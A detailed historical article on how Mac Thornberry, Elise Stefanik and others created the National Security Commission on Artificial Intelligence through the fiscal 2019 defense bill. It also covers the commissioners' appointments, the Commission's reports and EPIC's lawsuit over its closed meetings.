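# Mac Thornberry and the creation of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

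## The committee's case in 2018: a shrinking lead over China and Russia

William M. "Mac" Thornberry is a Republican who represented the Texas Panhandle in the US House of Representatives from 1995 to 2021. He chaired the House Armed Services Committee from 2015 until January 2019. In his last year as chairman, Congress passed a defense law that created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent federal body that advised the president and Congress until October 2021. Thornberry appointed Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, to the commission.

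Much of Thornberry's work as chairman concerned how the Department of Defense buys equipment. He told his committee in April 2018 that acquisition reform had been a major priority of the last three annual defense bills, partly to save money but mainly to make the department "more agile". The reforms created the post of Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering to drive innovation in the Pentagon. Michael Griffin, a former head of NASA, took up the post in February 2018.

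Those reforms became law through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets US defense policy and authorizes defense spending. Separate appropriations bills provide the money. The House and Senate armed services committees each write a version, which their chamber then amends and passes. Negotiators from both chambers agree on a single text, the conference report, which both chambers vote on before it goes to the president. A committee chairman decides which hearings to hold, proposes the draft that his members amend, and helps lead the negotiations with the other chamber. He cannot pass anything alone, and many provisions in the finished law come from other members. Because Congress has passed an NDAA every year for decades, members also use it to pass measures that might stall as separate bills.

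The House passed its version of the fiscal 2019 NDAA on May 24, 2018, by 351 to 66, and the Senate followed on June 18, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2019 National Defense Authorization Act*. Thornberry submitted the Congressional Record's *Conference Report and Explanatory Material Statement on H.R. 5515* (2018) on July 23, and the negotiators reported a revised text two days later. The House approved it by 359 to 54 and the Senate by 87 to 10. President Trump signed it on August 13, with spending close to the $708.1 billion he had requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2019 National Defense Authorization Act (H.R. 5515)* (2019).

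### January: China's plans and the next war

The committee's argument for the 2018 bill began with China. On January 9 its Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities, chaired by Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, heard testimony on Chinese work in AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. According to the transcript, *China's Pursuit of Emerging and Exponential Technologies* (House Armed Services Committee, 2019), Stefanik cited Beijing's published goal of dominating AI by 2030 and a projection that China would hold roughly 30 percent of the world's data by then. She added that Chinese dominance was not "a foregone conclusion", but that the United States needed a national science and technology strategy to close the gap.

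James Langevin of Rhode Island, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, cited a forecast that China could overtake the United States in total research spending by 2019. But he wanted a strategy that built up American strength and kept scientific collaboration open, and he warned against one designed merely to counter a single country.

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave the most precise evidence on AI. He ranked China "second only to the United States". Since 2014, he said, China had produced more papers than the United States on deep learning, a branch of AI, though he cautioned that more papers did not necessarily mean better research. At a leading AI conference in 2017, the two countries had roughly equal numbers of accepted papers. The United States still led in patents, but China's total was growing faster. Scharre thought China had a bigger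 advantage in moving AI from the laboratory to the military, because Chinese companies worked closely with the state while "largely self-imposed barriers" cut the Pentagon off from Silicon Valley.

The witness testified that the United States still led, but by a shrinking margin. Claudia Grisales (2018) nonetheless wrote of "a U.S. lag" in *Experts*, her report on the hearing for the newspaper Stars and Stripes. Stefanik took up the theme publicly later that month, voicing concern in The Washington Times (2018) that technology leaders, including the heads of Apple and Google, had gathered for an internet conference in Wuzhen, China, and not in the United States.

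On January 30, Thornberry chaired the House Armed Services Committee's hearing *Readying the U.S. Military for Future Warfare* (2018). He said that great powers can succumb to "change that they do not recognize or to which they do not adapt", and repeated the testimony of James Mattis, the secretary of defense, that the American advantage was eroding in every domain of warfare. Mattis had just released a National Defense Strategy that ranked competition with other states above terrorism. Thornberry asked the three witnesses whether they named Russia and China as the main threat because the strategy did, or because they believed it.

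Thomas Mahnken of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments and Jim Thomas of the Telemus Group both called a great-power war the most consequential danger, though Thomas thought it was perhaps not the most likely. Scharre, testifying again, disagreed with that ranking. He argued that terrorists had killed 3,000 people on September 11, 2001, and still threatened Americans directly, while Taiwan and Ukraine were interests abroad. When Thornberry pressed him, Scharre said the military had to be ready for both, and Thornberry agreed.

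Scharre accepted that the American lead was eroding. In a simulation by his colleagues, Chinese missiles destroyed more than 200 American aircraft on the ground and cratered every runway at US air bases in Japan. But he blamed slow purchasing and a Congress unwilling to cancel old programs, and he thought a $600 billion budget was ample. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked why a country that outspent its rivals three to one was not three times as effective. Mahnken answered that nobody had a basis for calling the American military the world's best at this kind of war, because no such war had ever been fought.

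AI was a small part of the discussion. Mahnken listed it, along with quantum technology and hypersonics (weapons that fly at more than five times the speed of sound), among the fields where the United States might be falling behind. When Stefanik asked how the country could match China's national technology plans, Thornberry called it an important question that needed more discussion, "because we see what others are doing". That was the closest he came to discussing AI that day. His closing question was about political warfare, the use of propaganda and influence to divide an opponent, and he was surprised that the witnesses had said so little about it.

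### April: Schmidt and the Pentagon's software

On April 17 Thornberry released his reform proposals for the fiscal 2019 bill and held a hearing on innovation the same morning. He linked the two in his opening statement, which appears in the House Armed Services Committee's *Promoting DOD's Culture of Innovation* (2019). Again citing Mattis, he said the American technological position had eroded against "our leading adversaries". He said past success might be part of the reason, since winners feel less need than losers to examine themselves. He wanted the department to become more innovative "in technology, in policies, and in thought", but he did not mention AI or China by name.

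Thornberry's witnesses were Griffin and Schmidt. Schmidt then chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon. Thornberry introduced him as speaking only for the Board, but Schmidt's written statement says he was testifying as a private citizen. Schmidt said in summary that the military had "fantastic people who are trapped in a very bad system". He described a minesweeper whose crew had just upgraded from Windows 95 to Windows XP, released in 2001, and a new aircraft whose processor was out of date the day it was deployed.

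He traced such cases to a single procedure. The Pentagon writes a full specification, hires a contractor to meet it, checks the product against it and considers the job finished. Commercial developers release something small, learn from its failures and keep revising. Under the Pentagon's method, a system could take 10 to 15 years to arrive, and nobody in 2001 could have written a useful specification for a 2018 smartphone. Griffin agreed and said good engineers also developed hardware by trial and revision.

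Schmidt went further on AI in his written testimony, *Statement of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2018), where he wrote that "DoD does not have an innovation problem; it has an innovation adoption problem." He compared AI to the two earlier "offsets", the Pentagon's word for technologies that cancel out an opponent's strengths. The first was nuclear weapons, and the second was precision munitions and stealth. The department was not keeping pace with industry or academia. It collected a great deal of data but did little to label or organize it, and it could not train AI systems without labeled data. The Board had proposed an AI center some 18 months earlier to coordinate the work and supply expertise while the military services ran their own projects. Schmidt warned that without such a common foundation, the department would soon fall too far behind to catch up.

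At the hearing Schmidt also told members of China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Griffin had heard that the Pentagon already had 592 separate AI projects, a figure he could not verify, and said they needed focus. Rick Larsen, a Democrat from Washington state, said that the government had controlled the development of the atomic bomb and the space program, but private companies had moved first on AI. He doubted that small Pentagon programs for borrowing their talent and tools would be enough. Schmidt replied that the government should fund more basic research, which had started much of the industry.

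Thornberry's questions were about procurement. He asked whether the Pentagon made it too hard for small, disruptive companies to win contracts, and whether a federal grant program for small businesses led to lasting work. When Griffin complained that he could not spend money on a problem that had no budget line, Thornberry wondered aloud about a pilot program with looser rules and conceded that Congress was "part of the problem by complaining when things do not work". Late in the session he asked whether the information technology industry was reluctant to work with the Pentagon, and Schmidt replied that startups mostly feared the cost of compliance. Stefanik had already asked more pointedly about Google employees' unease over Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to use AI on drone footage. Schmidt told her that Google had kept him out of the matter because of his two roles.

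### June: technology transfer

By June 21, when Thornberry held a hearing on the transfer of military technology, he was naming China explicitly. The House Armed Services Committee's *Military Technology Transfer* (2019) records him attributing much of the decline to "things we have done to ourselves", such as automatic budget cuts and the stopgap bills that hold spending at the previous year's level. He attributed another part to rivals who obtained American technology by legal and illegal means.

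Thornberry based this on a January 2018 study by the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, the Pentagon's office for dealing with technology startups. The study described industrial espionage, large-scale cyber theft, recruitment through associations in the United States, and universities where Chinese citizens made up 25 percent of graduate students in science and engineering. It cited an estimate that stolen intellectual property cost $300 billion a year, and found that the United States had no comprehensive policy in response. Thornberry acknowledged that this was "just one report", but said its conclusions sounded right to him after what the committee had heard that year.

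Adam Smith of Washington, the committee's ranking member (its senior member from the minority party), agreed that the American lead was shrinking but explained it differently. He said the biggest reason was that "the rest of the world is catching up". The Second World War had wrecked every other industrial power, he argued, and American dominance in the decades after it was never going to last. He thought stricter controls on Chinese buyers could slow the change but not stop it, and he also wanted an industrial policy and closer work with allies.

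Thornberry asked for advice on modernizing export controls and the reviews by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, the panel that screens foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. Griffin told him that the panel looked at one deal at a time and so missed the pattern across deals. Thornberry then asked whether to treat a Chinese company's investment as the Chinese government's. Anthony Schinella, the intelligence community's senior officer for military issues, said the risk varied but was never zero. When another witness cited a 2017 Chinese law that obliges all organizations and citizens to support intelligence work, Thornberry said that was "kind of what I thought."

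Here too it was the witnesses who brought up AI. Schinella listed it among the technologies China was investing in, and Eric Chewning, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy, said the department would have to be a "fast follower" of commercial companies in such fields.

In the public sessions of the three hearings he chaired, Thornberry argued for reform without using the words "artificial intelligence" or raising any risk from the technology itself. Stefanik and Schmidt made the part of the case that concerned AI. Three hearings are a small sample of what a chairman says in a year, and the April discussion continued in a classified session.

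### Who was ahead

How far the lead had shrunk depended on the comparison. Griffin said bluntly that the United States had done the pioneering research on hypersonic weapons and then chosen not to build them, while China went on to field a "very startling capability". The evidence for alarm was weaker on AI. Scharre ranked the United States first overall, but of the measures he cited, it led only in patents, where China was growing faster. Schmidt complained that the Pentagon trailed American industry. That could be true even if the United States led China, and it would call for different remedies than a national lag would.

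Defense officials also disagreed. In March 2018 Steven Walker, the director of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, denied that the United States was behind. Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense until 2017, said the AI contest was too close to call. At least for AI, the claim that the U.S. lead was shrinking is better supported than the claim that it was gone.

The final bill nevertheless treated AI as an area of competition with China and Russia. Lawmakers called the two countries "strategic competitors" that wanted to remake the world on authoritarian lines, in a passage quoted by the trade publication MeriTalk. The House committee's summary of the bill listed AI, quantum science and hypersonics among "strategic competitors' advances". The Senate Armed Services Committee's *FY19 NDAA Conference Report Summary* reported an increase of more than $600 million in research and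 development funding, most of it for science and technology, with an emphasis on fields such as AI, hypersonics and directed energy.

The House committee listed its measures on China separately, and these followed the June hearing more closely than the January one. They included a ban on federal purchases from the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. A speaker in the House debate of July 26 said that the ban also covered companies that bought from those suppliers, and that the bill contained the first update of the foreign investment laws in many years (Congressional Record, 2018). The Commission came from the argument about AI, and Will Thomas, writing for the American Institute of Physics, named Stefanik as the key lawmaker behind it.

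## How the Commission became law and how Schmidt came to join it

Stefanik first proposed the Commission in a bill, H.R. 5356, on March 20, 2018, ten weeks after her subcommittee's hearing on China. She said in a statement that leading the world in AI was critical not only to national security "but also to the development of our broader economy" (FedScoop, *Stefanik bill calls for commission to study AI's national security benefits*). Her bill, the *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2018), provided for an independent body of 11 members. The secretary of defense would appoint three, and the chairmen and ranking members of the House and Senate armed services committees would appoint two each, so Thornberry would have filled two seats.

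The bill did not advance on its own. Five House committees had jurisdiction over it because its subjects ranged from military AI to education and foreign investment. It gained eight cosponsors, five Republicans and three Democrats, but ProPublica's *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018) lists no action beyond referrals, the last on May 22.

### Into the defense bill

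Stefanik's subcommittee at first left the Commission out of its part of the NDAA. Section 1051 of its early May draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 5515—FY19 National Defense Authorization Bill*, instead ordered the secretary of defense to review AI through the Defense Innovation Board and the under secretary for research and engineering. That would have given the task to Schmidt and Griffin, the two witnesses at Thornberry's April hearing.

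The drafters kept much of Stefanik's wording and all of her definition of AI. They changed "the United States" to "the Department of Defense" throughout, and cut the items on international trends, the law of war and ethics. They probably made the change because a review confined to the Pentagon was clearly within the Armed Services Committee's jurisdiction.

On May 9 Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, and Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, introduced a companion bill, S. 2806, the U.S. Senate's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018). It raised the membership to 15 and gave seats to the commerce and intelligence committees as well as armed services. Ernst and Cortez Masto also gave the bill more of an economic focus. They added workers displaced by AI, theft of intellectual property and police use of AI to the list of subjects, and they wanted an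 economist as chair or vice chair. Commissioners who disagreed with a report could publish a dissent in its appendices.

Stefanik's May 22 amendment to the House NDAA brought back the independent commission. She took the 15 seats and the formula for filling them from the Senate bill. The House passed its NDAA two days later, and the agreement that House and Senate negotiators released on July 23 included the Commission, as C4ISRNET's *How Congress wants DoD to tackle AI and machine learning in 2019* (2018) reported. The president signed the bill into law on August 13.

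Stefanik deserves most of the credit for the Commission, and Ernst and Cortez Masto deserve some for its shape, because their names are on the bills and the amendment. Thornberry's name is on none of these, but he sponsored the NDAA itself, managed it on the House floor and submitted the conference report. As the leading House negotiator, he was well placed to keep the Commission out, so he must at least have accepted it.

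The many mentions of Thornberry in the floor record can mislead because, as chairman, he offered other members' amendments in large packages that the House could approve together. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2018) labels these "Thornberry en bloc" amendments. Only one amendment in the three packages of May 23 was his own, and it called for a study of how wind farms affect weather radar and military operations.

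### What section 1051 required

The enacted section kept the appointment formula of the May amendment. The secretary of defense chose two commissioners and the secretary of commerce chose one. The chairman and the senior minority member of six committees chose one each, for the other 12 seats. The committees were armed services and intelligence in each chamber, Senate Commerce, and House Energy and Commerce. Armed services leaders therefore picked four of the 15 commissioners, compared with eight of 11 under Stefanik's March bill, and Thornberry picked one instead of two.

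The law placed the Commission "in the executive branch", although members of Congress appointed most of its commissioners. In *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, Trump (2018) welcomed the Commission but objected that the separation of powers barred a body with 12 congressional appointees from sitting in the executive branch. He said his administration would treat it as an independent entity outside that branch.

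Congress told the Commission to review advances in AI and related technologies and to consider how the United States could develop them for its "national security and defense needs". The subjects it had to cover were:

- American competitiveness in AI, including public-private partnerships and investment
- ways to keep a technological advantage
- international cooperation and competition, including foreign investment
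- support for basic and advanced research
- education and incentives to recruit talent
- the risks of military AI, including the law of armed conflict and escalation
- ethics
- data standards and the sharing of training data
- ways to manage the technology as it evolves

The law was narrower than the bills that preceded it. Stefanik's March text had included "economic risk" in the Commission's purpose, and Ernst and Cortez Masto had written of "national and economic security needs". The final wording dropped both phrases, along with the references to displaced workers and the economist. Stefanik had asked about the ethics of AI in "future applications" generally, but Congress asked only about applications related to national security and defense, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018). Congress also narrowed the mandate to encourage data sharing, from data-driven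 industries in general to those connected with defense.

The May amendment already included the law of armed conflict, escalation and ethics, and the enacted section kept all three. Neither the amendment nor the enacted section mentions China. The item on military risk covers American advances as well as foreign ones, so the Commission had to consider whether the United States' own weapons could make a conflict harder to control. Thornberry had not raised that concern at his public hearings.

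Lawmakers were nonetheless thinking about China. Ylli Bajraktari, the Commission's executive director, said in 2023 that Congress had acted because technology executives kept saying Washington was not organized for what was coming, and because China was a well-resourced competitor with a clear strategy. He was speaking at an event his new organization held with the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, which published the transcript as *Thinking Forward After the NSCAI and CSC*.

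The Commission could spend up to $10 million of the Pentagon's money and would close on October 1, 2020, a date Congress later extended. It had to send the president and Congress an initial report within 180 days and a comprehensive one within a year, then another each year until it closed. C4ISRNET put the first deadline in February 2019, counting from the president's signature. But the Commission's own slides, *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), put it in May 2019, which fits a count from the November deadline for appointing members. The slides also list annual reports in August 2019 and August 2020 and a final report in October 2020. C4ISRNET's *Googlers headline new commission on AI and national security* asked whether $10 million and 22 months were enough to shape the future of AI, and answered "Probably not".

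Congress defined AI by listing five kinds of system or technique, any one of which was enough:

1. a system that performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or that learns from experience and improves when exposed to data
2. a system, in software, hardware or another form, that handles tasks calling for human-like abilities such as perception, planning or physical action
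3. a system designed to think or act like a human, including neural networks
4. a set of techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task
5. a system designed to act rationally, such as a software agent or a robot that pursues goals

The definition's wording had hardly changed since Stefanik's March bill. Davis Wright Tremaine called it quite broad, and its first item could cover an aircraft autopilot that uses no machine learning. A loose definition in a regulation can burden people nobody meant to regulate, but this one did little harm because it applied to an advisory body and only widened what the commissioners could study.

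### Section 238 and the oversight council

The Commission could only advise. Section 238, the act's other main provision on AI, required the secretary of defense to coordinate the department's efforts to develop and adopt AI, and to put a senior official in charge of that coordination. This addressed Griffin's complaint in April that the department's AI projects were scattered.

The provision came from the Senate. The bill the Senate passed in June, the *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018), has a section 226 with the same title, "Joint artificial intelligence research, development, and transition activities".

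Stefanik's subcommittee had proposed a committee for the same job. Section 921 of its draft would have created an Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Policy and Oversight Council under Griffin. Its members would have included the Pentagon's comptroller and general counsel, the heads of the military services and the director of DARPA. The council was to integrate the department's AI work, make sure good AI tools were available throughout the department, and improve research and policy.

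Despite the council's name, oversight was not among its stated purposes until Grace Meng, a New York Democrat, added it by amendment on May 23. The same day, Sheila Jackson Lee, a Texas Democrat, won an amendment requiring a planned report on AI to cover "Opportunities and Risks". In the final law, Congress chose a single responsible official instead of the council.

The Pentagon was already reorganizing, and that summer it set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. It planned to spend $1.7 billion on the center over five years, according to C4ISRNET, or 170 times the Commission's funding ceiling. In December Dana Deasy, the department's chief information officer, told Stefanik's subcommittee that the center would benefit from the Commission's recommendations and help carry them out.

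### Fifteen appointments

Thornberry announced on November 14, 2018, that he had appointed Schmidt. Adam Smith, the ranking member, named Eric Horvitz, the director of Microsoft Research Labs, the same day. The legal deadline had been November 13, according to the trade publication Inside Defense, so the two men had probably made their choices slightly earlier. It was still unclear whether anyone had filled the other 13 seats, according to FedScoop's *Alphabet, Microsoft leaders named to National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*.

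Schmidt was an obvious candidate. He had chaired the Defense Innovation Board since 2016, had sat on President Obama's council of science advisers, and had testified before Thornberry's committee in April. He was also still a technical adviser to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Horvitz had a comparable position in the industry, but he had also been president of the Association for the Advancement of AI, the field's main scientific society, and had helped found the Partnership on AI, where he worked on ethical, legal and safety questions.

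At the 2023 event, Schmidt said that "Mac Thornberry and a number of other people" had asked him to work on the Commission, amid a sense that AI was coming and that Washington "knew nothing about it". Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican who had co-chaired a similar commission on cybersecurity, joked that Thornberry and others had sought Schmidt out "because he's Eric Schmidt", while Gallagher had got his own place by texting the speaker of the House. These friendly recollections, from more than four years later, confirm that Thornberry asked Schmidt, but not that the idea was Thornberry's. Schmidt did not identify the other people.

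In January 2019, Inside Defense pieced together the full membership from congressional records. NSCAI later published a list with the same 15 names.

| Appointed by | Commissioner | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Mac Thornberry (R), House Armed Services | Eric Schmidt | Adviser to Alphabet, former chief executive of Google |
| Adam Smith (D), House Armed Services | Eric Horvitz | Microsoft Research Labs |
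| Jim Inhofe (R), Senate Armed Services | Katharina McFarland | Former Pentagon acquisition official |
| Jack Reed (D), Senate Armed Services | Robert Work | Former deputy secretary of defense |
| Devin Nunes (R), House Intelligence | Safra Catz | Chief executive of Oracle |
| Adam Schiff (D), House Intelligence | Steve Chien | NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory |
| Richard Burr (R), Senate Intelligence | Jason Matheny | Former head of the intelligence agencies' research arm |
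| Mark Warner (D), Senate Intelligence | Chris Darby | Head of In-Q-Tel, a CIA-backed venture fund |
| Greg Walden (R), House Energy and Commerce | Andy Jassy | Chief executive of Amazon Web Services |
| Frank Pallone (D), House Energy and Commerce | Mignon Clyburn | Former federal communications commissioner |
| John Thune (R), Senate Commerce | José-Marie Griffiths | President of Dakota State University |
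| Bill Nelson (D), Senate Commerce | Ken Ford | Florida Institute for Human & Machine Cognition |
| James Mattis, secretary of defense | William Mark | SRI International, a research institute |
| James Mattis, secretary of defense | Andrew Moore | Google Cloud AI |
| Wilbur Ross, secretary of commerce | Gilman Louie | Alsop Louie Partners, a venture capital firm |

Five of the 15 commissioners worked for or advised Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Oracle, or six if Louie's seat on a Google advisory board counts. The Pentagon chose Moore while he was still dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, but he had moved to Google by the time the Commission's membership became public. Some members' employers were direct rivals for government work, and Oracle and Amazon were then fighting in court over a huge Pentagon cloud computing program.

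Nobody coordinated the 14 people who made these appointments, so none of them decided that industry should have a third of the seats. Warner, who thought the formula allowed members of Congress to serve, first picked a fellow senator, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. He turned to Darby after the Senate Ethics Committee advised that Heinrich could not take the seat.

The law let the commissioners choose their chair. On January 18, 2019, *Former Google CEO selected to lead National Security Commission on AI* (Doubleday, 2019) reported that Schmidt would chair the Commission, with Work as vice chair. Work had directed Project Maven, the drone-footage program. He and Schmidt promised to publish the Commission's reports. Democrats had taken control of the House two weeks earlier, and Smith had replaced Thornberry as chairman of the House Armed Services Committee.

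## What the Commission advised and what its critics said, 2019 to 2021

### The first year

The Commission, or NSCAI, began work in March 2019. Its members kept their regular jobs. They met as a full body every other month and in smaller working groups every month, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2020), a ruling in a lawsuit over access to those meetings.

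In a July 2019 draft of its first update to Congress, NSCAI (2019) counted the 180-day deadline from the law's enactment, which meant the deadline had passed before the Commission started. Congress later used the fiscal 2020 NDAA to extend the Commission's life by a year, to October 2021, and make the final report due in March 2021.

NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019), published that November, was the commissioners' first full assessment. They made 27 initial judgments on research, the use of AI in national security, talent, the protection of American technology, and cooperation with allies. Overall, they found that the United States was strong in AI but that its government was not turning that strength into "specific national security advantages". Schmidt had told Thornberry's committee something similar in 2018.

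There was considerable evidence of American strength. About 80 percent of foreign students who earned computer science doctorates in the United States stayed there, and the country had more than 2,000 AI startups, twice as many as its nearest competitor. But federal funding for computer science research had risen by only 12.7 percent in five years, while the number of tenure-track posts in the field had grown by 118 percent. The National Science Foundation would have had to double its budget for basic AI research to fund the best proposals it received.

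The commissioners took a more cautious position on China in 2019 than they did later. They described espionage and the theft of research, but also reported warnings from companies and universities that cutting ties would deprive the United States of talent, markets and knowledge of Chinese advances. They wrote that the choice "need not be a binary one between cooperating and disentangling", and left the details for later.

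The commissioners also listed dangers that came from the technology itself, whoever used it. Some countries might field AI before it was ready. Systems that worked in a stable test environment might fail in a complex one, and several AI systems acting on one another could produce catastrophic results that nobody had predicted. The commissioners had no common position yet on autonomous weapons. They concentrated on "narrow" AI, built for particular tasks, and set aside artificial general intelligence, a system that could perform all the intellectual tasks humans can. They noted that experts disagreed widely about when such a system might appear.

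### Recommendations with the bill text attached

The commissioners decided to start giving advice before their final report. They released NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) in March 2020, shortly after the president's budget request, while Congress was working on the fiscal 2021 defense and spending bills.

The commissioners asked Congress to immediately double federal spending on AI research outside defense to $2 billion. They proposed $450 million more for the National Science Foundation, $200 million for the Department of Energy and smaller sums for other agencies. They wanted the head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to report directly to the secretary of defense. They also proposed a steering committee on emerging technology, run jointly by the deputies to the defense secretary, the nation's top military officer and the director of national intelligence.

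The commissioners also proposed adding computational thinking to the armed forces' entrance test and paying bonuses to employees who referred AI experts to the Pentagon. They wanted security agencies to document where each AI system's data came from, how the system had performed in tests and what other systems it depended on. They sent Congress and the executive branch a classified annex containing their recommendations on foreign threats.

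The Commission's staff then drafted legislation for many of these proposals in a second appendix. They wrote it mainly for the NDAA and left the section numbers blank for Congress to fill in. They called the text their "best effort" and deferred to lawmakers and their legal staff on the final wording.

The staff drafted text for a National AI Research Resource, for example, a cloud service that would give researchers and students computing power and government data they could not otherwise afford. The draft gave the National Science Foundation and the White House science office 30 days after enactment to set up a task force, which would have another 180 days to plan the service's ownership, governance and funding. A five-year pilot would follow. The staff defined "ownership" and "governance" so that an agency could not easily dispute what Congress had asked for.

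A member of Congress who liked the idea therefore had text ready to put into the defense bill that spring. This gave the Commission, which could only advise, a practical way to influence legislation. It also let the commissioners, a third of whom worked for or advised large technology companies, help word laws that affected their industry.

The Commission published a second set of recommendations, proposing 35 actions, in July 2020 and another interim report in October. It also issued papers on AI and the COVID-19 pandemic. Congress adopted some of its advice in the fiscal 2021 NDAA before the Commission finished its work.

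### The final report

The commissioners unanimously approved their 756-page final report at a public online session on March 1, 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications".

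In the executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report*, the commissioners judged that China could overtake the United States as the world's leader in AI within a decade "if current trends do not change". They based their statement that the United States was unprepared more on the state of its government than on this forecast. The business leaders among them were frustrated by how slowly agencies adopted AI, because they had seen other large institutions adopt it.

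They recommended spending on a scale far beyond that of their 2020 advice:

- $40 billion to expand federal AI research and give more people access to it, which Schmidt and Work called "a modest down payment"
- research funding outside defense that would double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026
- $8 billion a year for the Pentagon's AI research by 2025, as Thomas reported
- about $35 billion to revive the manufacture of advanced chips in the United States

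Schmidt and Work expected hundreds of billions more to follow. They compared the investment to the interstate highways, for which President Eisenhower and a Democratic Congress had committed $10 billion in 1956, or $96 billion in 2021 dollars. Congress never came near the research target. *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put federal spending on AI research outside defense at roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, against the $16 billion the Commission had advised for that year.

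Schmidt and Work argued for the chip funding by pointing out that a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made the vast majority of the world's most advanced chips. A shortage had just cost one American carmaker an estimated $2.5 billion, and a blockade would cost far more. The commissioners wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking, partly by working with allies to restrict exports of the equipment that makes advanced chips.

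The commissioners considered the shortage of skilled people the government's biggest obstacle. They proposed a Digital Service Academy to train technologists for government work, a civilian reserve of experts from industry and universities, and easier immigration for skilled workers. A new Technology Competitiveness Council under the vice president would set strategy. They wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025.

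Schmidt, Work and two other commissioners presented all this to two House subcommittees on March 12. Langevin now chaired one of them, with Stefanik as its senior Republican. In *Joint Written Testimony*, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) said they had drafted legislation and executive orders to go with the final report too, and would spend the Commission's remaining months on getting the advice carried out.

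### Autonomous weapons and nuclear command

By now the commissioners had concluded, in NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, that weapons that use AI to select or attack targets could comply with the laws of war if their makers designed and tested them properly and a human commander or operator authorized their use. They thought the Pentagon's existing procedures could ensure this, but saw little evidence that American rivals had equally strict ones.

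The commissioners therefore opposed a global ban, which they considered unworkable because no technical means existed to check whether other countries were complying. They also wanted the United States to be free to use the weapons. Many human rights and arms control advocates disagreed. They doubted that fully autonomous weapons could be trusted to obey the laws of war, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*.

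The commissioners accepted that unrestrained use of these weapons could start or widen a war by accident. They urged the United States to discuss the danger with Russia and China, agree on standards with allies, and fund research on how to verify a future treaty. China had resisted a formal dialogue on strategic issues for almost a decade, but the commissioners saw signs of new interest in talks about military AI.

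The commissioners also wanted the president to declare publicly that only humans could authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to ask Russia and China to do the same. No country could verify such a promise, but they thought a credible one would ease each government's fear that its rivals were automating their nuclear forces, and so give it less reason to automate its own. In a footnote they conceded that a promise would probably not sway leaders who trusted machines more than people to carry out a launch order. They still wanted AI to help with early warning, for instance by comparing data from several sensors to rule out false alarms.

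### Testing and reliability

A separate NSCAI chapter, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, covers how an agency could know that an AI system works. The commissioners wrote that current systems were often brittle near the limits of their abilities, and that those limits were hard to predict. They added that attackers could fool these systems, and that people working with them might trust them too much or too little.

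Standard military testing could not deal with these problems, so the commissioners called for "an entirely new type" of testing that would continue throughout a system's life. They recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, supply common measures of reliability. Designers would build systems that checked their own inputs and outputs and limited the damage when a component failed. Each security agency and military service would appoint a full-time official for responsible AI, a post that only the Pentagon then had. Staff would have a way to report irresponsible development, and people harmed by an AI system's actions would have a way to appeal.

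This advice is hard to reconcile with the chapter on weapons. If the Pentagon's existing procedures could already ensure that autonomous weapons were safe, it is unclear why the Pentagon needed a new kind of testing. The two positions are consistent only if the procedures were sound in principle but relied on tests that were not yet good enough. In that case, the commissioners' confidence in the weapons depended on unfinished technical work.

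### Closed meetings

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, said the public could not attend any of the Commission's full or working group meetings in its first year. In September 2019 EPIC asked for the Commission's records and access to its meetings. The Commission acknowledged the request but gave no other answer. EPIC filed its *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019) on September 27.

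EPIC relied on two laws. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request existing records from a federal agency. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires certain advisory bodies to announce their meetings, open them to the public and make their papers available without waiting for a request.

In December 2019 Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the Freedom of Information Act applied to the Commission. The act covers establishments in the executive branch, and Congress had placed the Commission "in the executive branch", the phrase Trump had objected to when he signed the bill. The government urged McFadden to read the law less literally, which he likened to "a stranger offering candy to a child" (quoted in EPIC 2019).

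The government then argued that if the Commission was an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee. McFadden rejected this too in June 2020. He also rejected a claim that the commissioners were permanent part-time federal employees, which would have exempted them from the open meetings law. He found that their posts were temporary and their schedule was irregular. He dismissed some of EPIC's claims on jurisdictional grounds but ruled that EPIC was entitled to an order compelling the Commission to open its meetings and publish its records.

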